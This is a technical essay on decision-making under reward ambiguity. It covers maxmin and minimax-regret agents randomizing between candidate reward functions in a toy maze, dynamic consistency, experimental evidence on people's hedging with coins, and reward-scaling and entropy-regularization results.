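Bade takes the other side of the dilemma. Her "semi-consistent" agent does not change its preferences when it learns the result of an independent coin, but it follows through on its plans when it receives information about the world. It adopts only plans that it knows it will carry out. She proves that such an agent chooses only among lotteries over the pure plans it ranked best beforehand. In the three-action example the zigzag is the only such plan, so the agent touches the zigzag.

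Bade argues against letting the agent be inconsistent about everything, because it could then be worse off for learning something. For example, an agent can bet on an event with a known probability of 0.6, bet against it, or take a lottery that wins slightly less than half the time. It would bet on the event. Now somebody draws a ball from an urn of black and yellow balls in unknown proportion. They send the signal "left" if the event happened and the ball is yellow, or if the event didn't happen and the ball is black, and "right" otherwise.

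Suppose that between a quarter and three quarters of the balls are yellow. After "left", the probability of the event could be anything from

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.25}{0.6 \times 0.25 + 0.4 \times 0.75} = \frac13 \qquad \text{to} \qquad \frac{0.6 \times 0.75}{0.6 \times 0.75 + 0.4 \times 0.25} \approx 0.82$$

The worst case is now about 0.33 for betting on the event and about 0.18 for betting against it, so the agent takes the lottery. After "right", the range and the choice are the same. Either signal leaves the agent about 0.1 worse off, because it makes the agent forget a probability that it knew. A semi-consistent agent keeps its original bet.

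Semi-consistency has a clear advantage as a theory of ambiguity-averse people, because semi-consistent agents can behave differently from every Bayesian. Extending Raiffa's point, Bade shows that if an agent is fully consistent and can randomize, some Bayesian could have made all of its choices, even when it receives signals along the way. In one of her examples of semi-consistency, the agent learns what it needs to know with probability 0.7. Otherwise it must choose between a safe action that pays 10 and two risky ones that pay 21 or 0, where the chance of winning each is anywhere from one third to two thirds. It takes the safe action because each risky one is worth only 7 in the worst case. Any Bayesian would expect at least 10.5 from one of the risky actions.

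Semi-consistency does not provide the hedge, though. A maxmin agent that could commit would toss a coin between the two risky actions and guarantee 10.5, and in the three-action example it would guarantee 0.5 instead of 0.4. Bade also points out that treating all lotteries over an agent's actions as its options implicitly assumes that the agent abides by the draw. The linear program that found the fair coin earlier makes this assumption because it searches over every stochastic policy, so it overstates the guarantee for an agent that will reconsider after the draw.

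### Planning for the contingencies the agent expects

Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, defends ambiguity models differently, arguing that theorists have been applying dynamic consistency to the wrong plans. His example is an investor in a company that is testing a drug. She knows that the probability of regular performance is one third, but not how the remaining two thirds divide between good and bad. Like Ellsberg's subjects with the three-colour urn, she prefers a bet on "regular" to a bet on "good", and a bet on "good or bad" to a bet on "regular or bad".

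The standard argument supposes that she will learn whether performance is bad. If it is not, both pairs of bets become the same choice between regular and good. If she is consistent and ignores history, she must make the same choice in both pairs in advance, and she doesn't. Hill replies that this follows only if she expects exactly that report. The company might instead report whether performance is good, publish everything, or publish nothing. If she thinks the company may publish nothing, for example, her choice in advance also covers the case where she learns nothing, and it can match what she would want in that case.

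He then supposes that she does expect exactly that report. He proves that a properly stated consistency condition then requires her set of probabilities to be rectangular, a condition much like the one that gives box-shaped reward sets. A person with such a set doesn't have Ellsberg's preferences, so the argument doesn't apply to her.

Hill's defence concerns information and helps less with a coin. An agent that tosses a coin and looks at it knows exactly what it will learn, so it cannot say that it was planning for some other contingency. If we extend the second half of his argument to the coin, the agent's probabilities must be rectangular with respect to the toss, which means that $r_1$ can be unlikely after heads and likely after tails. The coin then guarantees nothing, as with a box-shaped reward set. The agent touches the zigzag without inconsistency, but it loses the hedge. It must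 also entertain a link between the toss and the designers' goal, which it has no reason to believe in when the note was written beforehand.

### Handing the coin to someone else

The agent can also leave its later preferences alone but make sure that it cannot act on them. Kuzmics and colleagues did this for some of the bettors in their experiment. All the bettors could choose a known urn with a 49% chance of winning, or either colour from an unknown urn. Some were also offered a fourth option, in which a third party would toss a fair coin and the experimenter would place the matching bet for them. That option wins half the time whatever the unknown urn contains. Under any of the usual models of ambiguity aversion, a bettor offered this option would not choose the known urn, but a bettor who had to toss the coin and place the bet alone might.

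The maze agent could likewise hand control to a mechanism that tosses a coin and touches the chosen object. Before the toss, this is worth 0.5 to the agent, so it would give up as much as 0.1 of guaranteed return to use the mechanism. After the toss, it would want control back, since by its own rule that would raise its worst case from 0 to 0.4. The designer must therefore either prevent the agent from intervening or hide the result until it is too late to intervene. If the agent doesn't know which object is about to be touched, the mechanism is still worth 0.5 to it, so it has no reason to take back control.

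The binding doesn't have to be perfect. If the agent regains control with probability $\varepsilon$, whichever way the coin landed, and then touches the zigzag, its expected return under either reward is

$$0.5(1-\varepsilon) + 0.4\,\varepsilon = 0.5 - 0.1\,\varepsilon$$

A binding mechanism that fails half the time is still worth 0.45, which is more than the zigzag. This requirement is much weaker than Saito's condition, under which an agent that is only 75% confident that its coin hedges should not use it, because an agent whose binding fails falls back on a safe action, while an agent whose coin turns out to depend on the reward may get nothing.

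Binding the agent to the coin can do harm if evidence about the reward may arrive after the toss. An agent on its way to the gem might find the designers' note and learn that they wanted the line, but a mechanism that ignores everything after the toss would still have it touch the gem. The designer would do better to hold the agent to the coin when it has only recalculated its worst case, and release it when it has learned something about the reward. Bade's distinction between coins and signals is the right one to use here, although she uses it to let agents abandon their coins.

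### Programs that replan

Whether a program abides by its coin depends largely on when the worst-case calculation happens. Suppose the designers solve the linear program once, before the run, and install the resulting stochastic policy. At each step the program looks up the probabilities for its current state, draws an action and takes it. It does not compare the gem and the zigzag between the draw and the action, so it sticks to the result and gets the full 0.5 without any special mechanism.

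A program that solves the maxmin problem again at every step behaves differently. Suppose a corridor has the gem at one end and the red line at the other, with the agent in the middle, five steps from each. There is no zigzag, touching an object ends the episode, and $\gamma = 0.9$. From the middle, the best plan is to toss a fair coin and walk to the chosen end, which guarantees an expected return of $0.5 \times 0.9^5 \approx 0.295$.

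Now let the agent replan from each square. Suppose it is $k$ steps from the gem and $10-k$ from the line. Heading for the gem earns $0.9^k$ under $r_1$, and heading for the line earns $0.9^{10-k}$ under $r_2$. To equalize the two rewards, it should head for the gem with probability

$$x = \frac{0.9^{10-k}}{0.9^{k} + 0.9^{10-k}}$$

The probability of heading for the gem falls as the agent gets closer to it. It is 50% in the middle, about 40% three steps away, and 30% one step away. The nearer object needs less probability to give the same discounted return, so each new plan tends to send the agent back towards the middle. The agent takes about 74 steps on average to reach either end, compared with 5 if it abides by its first toss. Its expected discounted return under either reward is $0.5 \times 0.9^{25}$, or about 0.036. This is about an eighth of what it would get by abiding by the first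 toss, even though it chooses the plan with the best guarantee at every square.

An agent can undo a hedge by replanning, even if it hasn't seen the result of a coin toss. In the earlier insurance example, the agent guaranteed 0.25 by tossing a coin in the second state to offset the bad cases in the first. If it replans once it is in the second state, the first state no longer matters, so it takes the safe action. Assessed before the starting state is known, an agent that replans this way guarantees only 0.

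*Dynamic consistency for stochastic optimal control problems* considers planners that solve a new problem at each step, and calls them dynamically consistent if the original solution remains optimal in all the later problems. The paper links this to the choice of state variable, the information the planner carries from one step to the next. In the corridor, the agent's square is enough to carry out the original plan, because an agent to the left of the middle must have drawn left. But it isn't enough to find the plan again by re-solving the maxmin problem.

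The agent will abide by the coin if it stores the least favourable prior and, after the first toss, replans as though it were a Bayesian who believed it. This works because any action that a maxmin plan might draw is a best choice under that prior. From the middle of the corridor, the prior gives each reward a probability of one half. One step from the gem, carrying on is worth $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$ and turning round is worth $0.5 \times 0.9^9 \approx 0.19$, so the agent carries on. In the three-action example, the gem is worth 0.5 after the toss and the zigzag 0.4, so the agent touches the gem.

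But the stored prior is not always enough. In the three-action example, the gem and the line tie under that prior, so the agent must also store the result of the toss and use it to break the tie.

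## What people do when offered a coin in experiments

If Raiffa was right, anyone who dislikes unknown odds and follows his argument should accept an experimenter's offer to toss a coin and place the matching bet, which also commits them to the result. Economists have made this offer to students with small sums of money at stake, and many turn it down.

### A coin against a known urn

Kuzmics and colleagues ran their experiment at the University of California, Santa Barbara, in 2018 and 2020. Students could win $10 by guessing the colour of a ping-pong ball. The known urn held 49 white and 51 red balls, and the unknown urn held 100 balls, each green or yellow. Each student made only one choice, because a second bet could have hedged the first. All of them could bet on white, green or yellow, and some could also choose to flip a coin and bet on green after heads or yellow after tails.

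A Bayesian never bets on white here, because green or yellow must have a chance of at least 50%. An ambiguity-averse student may bet on white, but only when no coin is on offer. One of the students drew both balls and showed them before tossing the coin. The coin should therefore be worth its full 50% even in the models of Saito and of Ke and Zhang, where a coin can lose its value if it is tossed too early.

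Some groups watched short videos before choosing. One video explained the ball-first calculation, in which the coin wins half the time, and another the coin-first calculation, in which the odds stay uncertain. Neither video recommended a choice. Groups without the coin option saw versions about a coin they could imagine tossing.

| Videos watched | Bet on white, no coin on offer | Bet on white, coin on offer | Took the coin |
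|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 of 58 (45%) | 20 of 54 (37%) | 14 of 54 (26%) |
| Ball-first only | 12 of 44 (27%) | 14 of 48 (29%) | 32 of 48 (67%) |
| Coin-first only | not run | 18 of 44 (41%) | 18 of 44 (41%) |
| Both | 35 of 60 (58%) | 13 of 56 (23%) | 31 of 56 (55%) |

Among students who saw no video, those offered the coin bet on white about as often as those who were not (p = 0.402). The videos added no fact that affects the payoffs, but among students offered the coin, choices after both videos differed from choices after none (p = 0.007). Kuzmics and colleagues conclude that many students had not fully understood the bets from the instructions alone, even though the instructions were complete.

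The direction of the changes is less certain. The fall in bets on white from 37% to 23% has a p-value of 0.057, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The rise from 45% to 58% without the coin has a p-value of 0.142, so it could easily be chance. The clearest result is the gap between 58% and 23% after both videos (p < 0.001), but Kuzmics and colleagues say they thought of this comparison only after seeing the data. Chance is still an unlikely explanation for such a large gap, but the result needs to be replicated in an experiment that specifies the comparison in advance.

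They read the pattern as support for ambiguity aversion. After hearing both sides, students bet on white more often when an ambiguity-averse person could justify it, and less often when nobody could. They estimate that at least 23% of students fit no theory of ambiguity aversion, up to 35% are ambiguity-averse in the usual sense, and the rest could be Bayesians. The 35% is 58% minus 23%, which assumes that anyone who bets on white with a coin available would also do so without one. This can't be checked from the data because no student faced both situations.

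The students who took the coin are hard to classify. A Bayesian is willing to take it only if she thinks green and yellow are exactly equally likely, but many people might think so when they have no information about the box. Both an ambiguity-averse student and a Bayesian with that belief might therefore take the coin, as we would expect from Kuzmics's theorem.

### Payment by lottery as a hidden coin

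Experimenters often ask people several questions and pay for only one answer, chosen at random, to keep one answer from affecting another. In an experiment on ambiguity, however, the random choice can let people hedge against the ambiguity, as Raiffa's coin does.

Baillon, Halevy and Li tested this with 434 students in Rotterdam in *Randomize at your own Risk* (2021, published in *Econometrica* in 2022). A known bag held one red and one blue chip, and an unknown bag held two chips whose colours the students weren't told. A winning bet paid €10 from the known bag and €10.20 from the unknown one. Students in the control group picked a colour and then a bag, and that choice counted. Students in the other groups chose a bag for a bet on red and a bag for a bet on blue, and a die roll decided which choice counted.

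A student who chooses the unknown bag both times has an even chance of €10.20 whatever is in it, compared with an even chance of €10 from choosing the known bag both times. An ambiguity-averse student who looks at both choices together should therefore take the unknown bag twice, while one who considers each choice separately should take the known bag twice.

In the control group, 50% chose the known bag. In the groups with the die, 25% to 29% chose it for both colours. Baillon and colleagues infer that about half of the ambiguity-averse students treated their choices as one problem and the other half treated each choice separately. If so, experiments that pay this way can make ambiguity aversion look much rarer than it is.

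Baillon and colleagues point out that guessing would produce similar numbers. Students who guessed would choose the known bag half the time when asked once, and would choose it both times a quarter of the time when asked twice. But guessing would also make the four possible pairs of answers equally common, and they were not. Across the two groups with two questions, 72 students chose the unknown bag twice, 47 chose the known bag twice, 40 chose the known bag only for red and 15 only for blue. This rules out pure guessing but not occasional mistakes, and a student who answers two questions has two chances to make one. Baillon and colleagues also accept that some students may have followed a simple rule of thumb instead of working out a hedge.

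### Whether the order of events matters

Before choosing, each student in one of these groups drew a sealed envelope containing the question that would count. In another group, a die roll picked the question after the draw from the bags. If people reason coin-first, the envelope gives them no hedge, so the envelope group should have chosen the known bag as often as the control group, but it didn't. The proportion choosing the known bag was 28.7% with the envelope and 25.3% with the later roll, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.73). Baillon and colleagues had expected the envelope to matter and wrote that they were "genuinely surprised".

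They then varied when the unknown bag was filled with chips, which matters in the models of Saito and of Ke and Zhang. In those models, the envelope draw can't serve as a hedge if the experimenter fills the bag afterward, so the known bag should be as popular as in the control group. It was 11 percentage points less popular (p = 0.093). The pandemic cut the study short at 215 participants, well below the planned 80 in each of four groups. On these numbers, perhaps a quarter of the ambiguity-averse students hedged regardless of the order, and the rest either treated the questions separately or cared when the bag was filled.

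Students who hedged anyway had good reason to. The experimenter filled the bag without knowing what any student had chosen, so the late filling gave no student grounds to expect chips that would work against their choice.

An earlier experiment directly tested whether it matters when the coin is tossed. In *Hedging and Ambiguity* (2016), Oechssler, Rau and Roomets had students in Heidelberg bet €5 on the colour of a marble drawn from a bag of 24 blue and yellow ones. Each student named one colour for heads and one for tails, and could hedge by naming different colours, which gave an even chance of winning whatever the mix. In one group of 60, a participant tossed the coin after the draw. In a second group of 58, the toss came between the decision and the draw. In a third group of 60, a participant tossed the coin before the decision without showing the result. Only about a third of the first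 group hedged, and the other groups did not differ significantly from it. Their 2019 journal article, *Hedging, ambiguity, and the reversal of order axiom*, also concludes that order does not seem to matter and that few people hedge.

Neither conclusion is very secure. With groups of 60, a difference of less than about 17 percentage points would not have counted as significant. A student who thinks blue and yellow equally likely also loses nothing by naming blue twice, so students who didn't hedge may not have disliked hedging. Students named blue twice much more often than yellow twice, and blue came first on the answer sheet, which suggests that many were indifferent and ticked the first box.

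Dominiak and Schnedler (2011), in *Attitudes toward uncertainty and randomization*, asked how much people would pay for various bets, including a ticket whose colour depended on a coin. Only 6 of 35 ambiguity-averse subjects preferred this ticket to the two bets it combined. Others valued it less than either bet, which no standard theory of ambiguity aversion predicts. Bleichrodt and colleagues suggest that people may dislike a bet because it is complicated. Baillon and colleagues object that the experiment paid for every decision, at about ten cents each, so a subject who bet on both colours was already insured and did not need the coin.

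Subjects in the earlier studies seemed to undervalue the coin, but those in the most recent test seemed to like it too much. Calford (2026), in *Randomization preference and the reversal of order axiom*, compared expected utility, Raiffa's view that a coin helps whatever the timing, and the theories in which timing matters. His subjects strongly preferred to randomize, and often did so even when another option was better by any reasonable standard. None of the theories fits this behavior.

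### Randomizing without a reason to hedge

If people keep randomizing when they are offered something better, hedging alone cannot explain it. In *Stable Randomization*, Agranov, Healy and Nielsen asked people to make the same choice twenty times at once, in games and in individual decisions. A sizeable share mixed their answers in every setting, even when one option was clearly the best. Some of these people stopped after an intervention, so their mixing was probably a mistake. In *Ranges of Randomization* (2025), most subjects chose to randomize in most questions, and kept doing so even when the value of one option changed a lot.

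Adeney, in *Motivating Mixtures*, tried to separate the reasons people randomize, using lotteries with known odds. Fewer than 15% of the observations were consistent with a real preference for mixtures, and about 75% with ordinary preferences plus noise. The proportions could differ for ambiguous bets, where hedging has a purpose. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, studied choice under uncertainty and found evidence of three motives for deliberately randomizing: indifference, hedging, and an inability to rank the options.

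The last of these makes it harder to infer a preference for hedging from the choice of a coin. A maxmin agent in the maze tosses its coin because it ranks the toss above the zigzag, but a student who takes the coin may have no such ranking and may only want to avoid making the decision.

### Abandoning the hedge

Bleichrodt and colleagues let bettors decide how to use the result of the coin, which the experiments so far had not. A student who was not betting filled a bag with 200 numbered cards, 66 red and 134 blue or yellow in proportions unknown to the bettors. Every colour had as many odd cards as even ones, so whether the number was odd gave no clue to the colour and could serve as a fair coin. The 157 students each named a colour to bet on if the drawn card was odd and another if it was even, for a prize of €10.

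Naming blue for odd and yellow for even wins on 67 cards whatever the proportions, and naming red both times wins on 66, so the hedge is worth five cents more. The student who had filled the bag and already drawn the card then revealed whether it was odd or even, and the bettors chose again. A student who had hedged and learned that the card was odd held a bet on blue with unknown odds, and could swap it for a bet on red that she knew would win 33 times in 100. The maze agent is in a similar position after its toss, with a known but modest alternative still available.

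Two earlier questions had identified 51 students as ambiguity-averse, and 22 of them had chosen a hedge. After the announcement, 17 of these 22 switched to red and 4 kept their plan. Among all 51, 47% broke dynamic consistency, while 26% broke consequentialism by choosing differently than they had with no history (p = 0.04). Bleichrodt and colleagues think the 47% understates how inconsistent the students were. Most of the ambiguity-averse students who satisfied both principles had named red both times from the start, so they had no plan to abandon only because they had passed up the better odds.

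The students did not know that they would choose twice, so we don't know from this experiment whether they would have avoided the hedge in advance, as Bade's semi-consistent agent does, or kept to it if warned. Each student was also paid for one of their four choices, which they had drawn in a sealed envelope at the start. Since the envelope did not stop students from hedging in the study by Baillon and colleagues, the 51 may be an undercount. The five cents may also have been too little to make some students think the problem through.

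### What people endorse after reflection

Kuzmics and colleagues call a choice normatively appealing if a person still makes it after thorough reflection, a definition that goes back to Ellsberg's thesis. Reflection can correct a misunderstanding, as it probably does when a student gives up white for the coin after hearing why the coin wins half the time. It can also show that people keep an attitude despite criticism. After hearing Raiffa's argument alongside the opposing one, most students still bet on white when they had only an imaginary coin.

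People's choices depend heavily on which arguments they consider, though. Without the coin option, 27% bet on white after hearing only the ball-first argument, and 58% did after hearing both. Raiffa's students had heard his side from Raiffa himself. The coin-first video is accurate, but it omits that the unknown chances after heads and after tails average to one half when the box is already full. A student the video persuades may have found a good reason to distrust the coin or may have missed that fact, and her bet on white doesn't show which. Afterwards, 27 of 162 students without the coin option said the videos had made their preferences less clear, compared with 6 of 202 with it.

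Other forms of reflection support the opposite view. Kuzmics and colleagues note that when people discuss such bets in groups, their choices on the whole move towards ambiguity neutrality. They also describe a study of known risks by Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck, who showed people that their choices conflicted with a principle they had endorsed. People changed the choice in 47% of cases and withdrew their endorsement in 13%.

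*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods for detecting mistakes in risky choices: looking for specific misconceptions, asking people how confident they are, and checking whether the same behaviour appears in a related problem where it is objectively wrong. The three methods identified different choices as improvable. There is no comparable test for ambiguous bets, but the result is a reason not to treat any one procedure as the measure of considered judgement.

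Even a perfect experimental procedure would not answer the maze agent's question, because it would show what people endorse, and the agent's guarantee does not depend on that. In the Santa Barbara experiment, the coin wins 50% of the time and the white ball 49%, whichever most students prefer. In the maze, the coin is worth 0.5 if the reward is independent of the toss and the agent has to follow the result. A survey cannot show whether either condition holds, or whether the agent has good enough evidence to use a single probability, which would make the coin unnecessary.

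Some of the reasons people avoid a coin apply only to people. A student may find it hard to toss a fair coin in her head or may not trust herself to obey it, whereas a program can draw a random number and carry out the matching action. The experiments are more informative about the people a system acts for than about the system itself, since those people might object to a coin deciding something that matters to them. Ten-dollar bets on coloured balls are weak evidence even of that, because the bettors risked only their own small winnings and the best choice was worth only five or ten cents more than the second-best.

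## How the choice and scaling of candidate rewards change the mixture

A student in Santa Barbara who hedged between green and yellow knew that either bet would pay $10 if it won. Candidate reward functions have no common unit like dollars. The maze agent tosses a fair coin because each of its candidates assigns 1 to the right object and 0 to the wrong one, but its evidence may also be consistent with other values.

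Grand-Clément points out that multiplying a reward function by a positive number or adding a constant does not change which policies are optimal for it. Someone who infers a reward function from a person's choices can therefore learn it only up to a scale and a shift. This does not matter when there is one candidate. With two, the agent compares numbers from different functions, and an arbitrary choice of scale can determine what it does.

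### The same preferences in different numbers

Without the zigzag, the agent can touch only the gem (A) or the red line (B). If it touches the gem with probability $x$, its expected reward with the original numbers is $x$ under $r_1$ and $1-x$ under $r_2$, so the maxmin rule gives $x = 1/2$.

Doubling $r_2$ gives the earlier case in which the line pays 2, and $x$ rises to 2/3.

Suppose they add 1 to every payoff under $r_2$ instead of doubling it. The gem now pays 1 and the line 2, so the agent expects $x$ under $r_1$ and $2-x$ under $r_2$. Its return under $r_1$ is the lower one unless $x = 1$, so it does best by going to the gem every time. It has stopped randomizing, although under $r_2$ the line still beats the gem by exactly as much as before. A constant $c$ between −1 and 1 gives $x = (1+c)/2$, so a designer can produce any mixture with a number that has no bearing on which object is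 better. (The constant belongs on the return for the whole episode. If the episode lasts until the agent touches something, a constant at every step would reward dawdling.)

Minimax regret compares each return with the best one available under the same reward. With the original numbers, the regrets are $1-x$ under $r_1$ and $x$ under $r_2$, so the minimax-regret policy is again a fair coin. The added constant raises the best return under $r_2$ and the agent's own return by the same amount, so the regrets don't change. Doubling $r_2$ raises the regret under $r_2$ to $2x$, and setting $1-x = 2x$ gives $x = 1/3$.

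| Candidates | Weight on the gem, maxmin | Weight on the gem, minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| Original $r_1$ and $r_2$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $r_2$ doubled | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 added to $r_2$ | 1 | 1/2 |

If the designers multiply $r_2$ by $k$, the weight on the gem is $k/(1+k)$ under maxmin and $1/(1+k)$ under minimax regret. These two weights add up to 1, so rescaling a candidate moves them by the same amount in opposite directions.

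Doubling $r_2$ shifts the maxmin and minimax-regret mixtures in opposite directions. A maxmin agent maximizes its lowest expected reward across the candidates. The doubling raises its expected reward if $r_2$ is true, so it can put more probability on the gem. An agent that minimizes its maximum regret puts more probability on the line, because missing the line now loses it twice as much reward if $r_2$ is true.

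The maxmin response makes sense if the two returns belong to two people and the aim is to help whichever is worse off. It makes less sense for a single group of designers whose wishes are in doubt. If they might care twice as much about lines as they would about yellow things, that seems a reason to touch the line more often. A Bayesian would agree, since doubling $r_2$ has the same effect on expected return as doubling the odds that $r_2$ is true. A Bayesian would also ignore the added constant, which raises every policy's expected return equally. So every rule here needs a common unit for the candidates, but only maxmin also needs a common zero.

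### Minimax regret with uncertain rewards

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, applied this rule to agents that know their reward function only up to a set. In the notation used earlier, with $\mu$ for the agent's state-action frequencies and $\nu$ for those of a rival policy, the problem is

$$\min_{\mu \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \; \max_{\nu \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \sum_{s,a} \big(\nu(s,a) - \mu(s,a)\big)\, r(s,a)$$

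If the solution is $\delta$, no other policy can beat the agent's by more than $\delta$ in expected return, whichever reward in the set is true. They prefer this criterion to maxmin, which they find too conservative, because it penalizes a policy under a reward only if another policy would do better under that same reward.

The computation is easy for a short list of candidates. One finds the best return under each candidate, then solves the earlier linear program, minimizing the largest shortfall instead of maximizing the guaranteed return. It is much harder if the set contains infinitely many rewards. Regan and Boutilier begin with a few pairs of rewards and rival policies, find the best policy against those, add the pair that gives this policy its largest shortfall, and repeat. Finding that pair is the slow part, since it needs a yes-or-no variable for every action in every state. *A Geometric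 Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) also treats the problem as intractable in general and looks for faster methods.

Huan Xu and Shie Mannor studied regret with uncertain rewards in 2009, and *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020) cites them for the point that hedging generally requires a stochastic policy. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) considers finite sets of decision problems that may differ in their rewards, but allows only deterministic policies without memory. In the example of the gem and the line, that restriction doubles the largest regret from 1/2 to 1.

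An agent that minimizes its largest regret may need to randomize even when a maxmin agent doesn't. Regan and Boutilier put separate upper and lower bounds on each reward, which makes the reward set a box, and a maxmin agent facing a box never needs to randomize. Suppose the gem and the line can each be worth anything from 0 to 1, independently, and the zigzag is worth 0.4. The maxmin agent touches the zigzag, but its regret could be as high as 0.6, because the gem or the line might be worth 1. If the agent instead tosses a fair coin to choose between the gem and the line, its largest regret is 0.5, which occurs when one is worth 1 and the other 0. If both are worth 0, its regret is 0.4, the value of the zigzag. So an agent that minimizes its largest regret tosses the coin, provided that the reward doesn't depend on how the coin lands.

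Randomizing can also make the computation easier. *Randomized Minmax Regret for Combinatorial Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2014) deals with choosing a set of items when each item's cost lies in an interval. A planner who must pick one set has to solve an integer program, but one who may randomize can solve its linear relaxation, which replaces the yes-or-no variables with fractions.

Minimax regret has a defect: adding an option that the agent never takes can change its mixture. This may be one reason why Savage suggested the rule without endorsing it. Suppose the maze also has a trapdoor that gives a return of 1.5 under $r_2$ and −10 under $r_1$. The agent should never use it, and doesn't under either maxmin or minimax regret. A maxmin agent still touches the gem with probability 1/2. Under minimax regret, the best available return under $r_2$ is now 1.5, so the regret there is $1.5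 - (1-x) = 0.5 + x$. Setting this equal to the regret under $r_1$, $1-x$, gives $x = 1/4$, down from 1/2 without the trapdoor.

### Putting the candidates on a common scale

One remedy is to rescale each candidate reward so that its best policy returns 1 and its worst returns 0. This undoes both the doubling and the added constant. It also makes the two rules identical, because regret is then 1 minus the return, so the policy with the highest minimum return also has the lowest maximum regret.

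However, rescaling by the range can go badly wrong when an option is disastrous under one candidate reward, as the trapdoor is under $r_1$. The payoffs under $r_1$ now run from −10 to 1. Rescaled, the gem is worth 1, the line 10/11 and the trapdoor 0, so the gem and the line are almost equal. Under $r_2$ the gem is worth 0, the line 2/3 and the trapdoor 1. The best mixture for these values touches the line with probability 33/41 and the trapdoor with probability 8/41. If $r_1$ were true, the agent would lose 10 nearly one time in five, because rescaling sets the worst outcome to 0 however bad it is.

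A better way to set the scale is to use outcomes whose values the candidates agree on. The maze agent was trained on a yellow diagonal line. If touching the line gave a reward of 1 and touching nothing gave 0, every candidate that fits the training data must assign those two values, which fixes its zero and its unit. This still assumes that a red line is worth as much to designers who want lines as a yellow line was. That assumption is debatable, but unlike the choice of constant, it is about what the designers want. An agent that has seen only choices, not rewards, cannot set the scale this way.

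One can also ask people questions of the form "is this reward at least $b$?", as Regan and Boutilier do, and each answer tightens one of the bounds. Because people find it hard to put numbers on their preferences, Regan and Boutilier suggest recasting the question as a standard gamble, a choice between a sure outcome and a lottery. If a designer is indifferent between having the agent touch the zigzag for certain and a lottery with a 40% chance of the ideal object and a 60% chance of nothing, the zigzag is worth 0.4 on a scale where nothing is 0 and the ideal object is 1. The gamble places every outcome between two reference points for one person, but it cannot show whether the ideal object would matter more to that person if lines were the true goal than if yellow things were.

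### Adding one extreme candidate

Adding a candidate to the set can only lower a policy's worst case, and a single candidate can determine the decision. Suppose $r_3$ is $r_2$ with 10 subtracted, so the gem pays −10 and the line −9. The agent's lowest return is now always the one under $r_3$, so it goes straight to the line, even though $r_3$ ranks policies the same way as $r_2$. Under minimax regret, adding $r_3$ has no effect.

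A candidate with higher stakes changes the mixture under both rules. If $r_3$ pays −10 for the gem and 0 for the line, a maxmin agent never chooses the gem. A minimax-regret agent balances regrets of $1-x$ and $10x$, where $x$ is the probability of choosing the gem, so it chooses the gem with probability 1/11. Neither rule uses probabilities over the candidates, so a far-fetched candidate counts as much as a plausible one once it is in the set.

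The agent can escape this without a full prior if it can put a low enough upper limit on the probability of the disastrous candidate $r_3$. Suppose that limit is $p$, and the agent judges each policy by the worst distribution that respects it. When $x$ is below one half, raising it then gains $1-p$ per unit in the worst case and loses $10p$. If $p$ is below 1/11, or about 9%, the gain is larger and the agent returns to its fair coin.

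When uncertainty consists of many separate possible errors, planning for the worst case means assuming that they all occur at once. Mannor and colleagues instead bound the number of errors, assuming that each state's parameters differ from their estimates independently and with small probability. With 1,000 states and a 1% chance for each, their formula implies that there is a 95% probability that at most 18 states will differ, so a planner can ignore the cases where hundreds do. The formula doesn't help with the gem and the line, because whether the designers wanted yellow things or lines is a single uncertainty that affects every state together.

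### An entropy bonus as a worst case over rewards

Many reinforcement learning programs randomize because their designers add an entropy bonus, like the one in Park and colleagues' example, mainly to keep them exploring. Mathematically, an agent with such a bonus is a maxmin agent with a particular reward set, even though exploration seems unrelated to doubt about the reward.

For a policy $\pi$ and any other distribution $q$ over the same actions,

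$$-\sum_a \pi(a) \log q(a) \;\ge\; -\sum_a \pi(a) \log \pi(a)$$

The right side is the entropy $H(\pi)$. The left side is the cross-entropy, which one can read as the average surprise of an observer who predicts the agent's actions using $q$. An observer with the wrong probabilities is more surprised on average than one who knows the policy, so the two sides are equal only when $q = \pi$. Multiplying by the size of the bonus, $\tau$, and adding the expected reward gives

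$$\min_{q} \sum_a \pi(a)\,\big[\,r(a) - \tau \log q(a)\,\big] \;=\; \sum_a \pi(a)\, r(a) \;+\; \tau H(\pi)$$

An agent that maximizes the right side therefore follows the maxmin rule over the rewards $r - \tau \log q$, one for each distribution $q$. Each candidate adds the most reward to actions that $q$ makes unlikely, so the worst candidate for the agent is the one whose $q$ matches the agent's own policy. In a problem with many states, the same argument works with a separate $q$ for each state.

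Suppose the agent uses $r_1$ alone, which gives 1 for the gem and 0 for the line. With $\tau = 1$, it touches the gem with probability $e/(1+e)$, about 0.73. The worst candidate has $q = (0.73, 0.27)$ and gives a reward of 1.31 for either object. The agent is then indifferent between the objects, just as a maxmin agent is indifferent between the actions it mixes under the least favourable prior.

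Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove a version of this for problems with many steps. For every policy, the entropy objective equals the policy's lowest return over a set of rewards near the original one, and the worst of these is $r - \log \pi$. The set limits how far the rewards can be lowered on average over the states the policy visits, so it changes with the policy. In four simulated control tasks, agents with and without the entropy bonus could both earn a high return on the original reward, but only those with the bonus did well on the worst one. That test proves little, because scoring a policy on $r - \log \pi$ means scoring it on the entropy objective. In a more independent test, they placed a new obstacle in the way of a simulated robot pushing a puck to a goal. The policy with the bonus often got round it, while the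 ordinary one almost always hit it. But this test changed the robot's surroundings, not its goal. Their analysis and experiments also show that the benefit appears only with relatively large bonuses.

*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) proves a more general result, which covers any objective that is concave in the state-action frequencies, including some for imitating an expert without a reward. The adversary may choose any reward but is penalized for departing from the original. With an entropy bonus, this penalty rises exponentially as the rewards fall. In the two-object example with $\tau = 1$, the penalty is 0.86 for lowering the gem's reward by 1 and 9.5 for lowering it by 3. The paper also proves that the policy found with the bonus is optimal for the adversary's final choice of reward. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because in the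 example that reward is the same for both objects, so always touching the line is also optimal.

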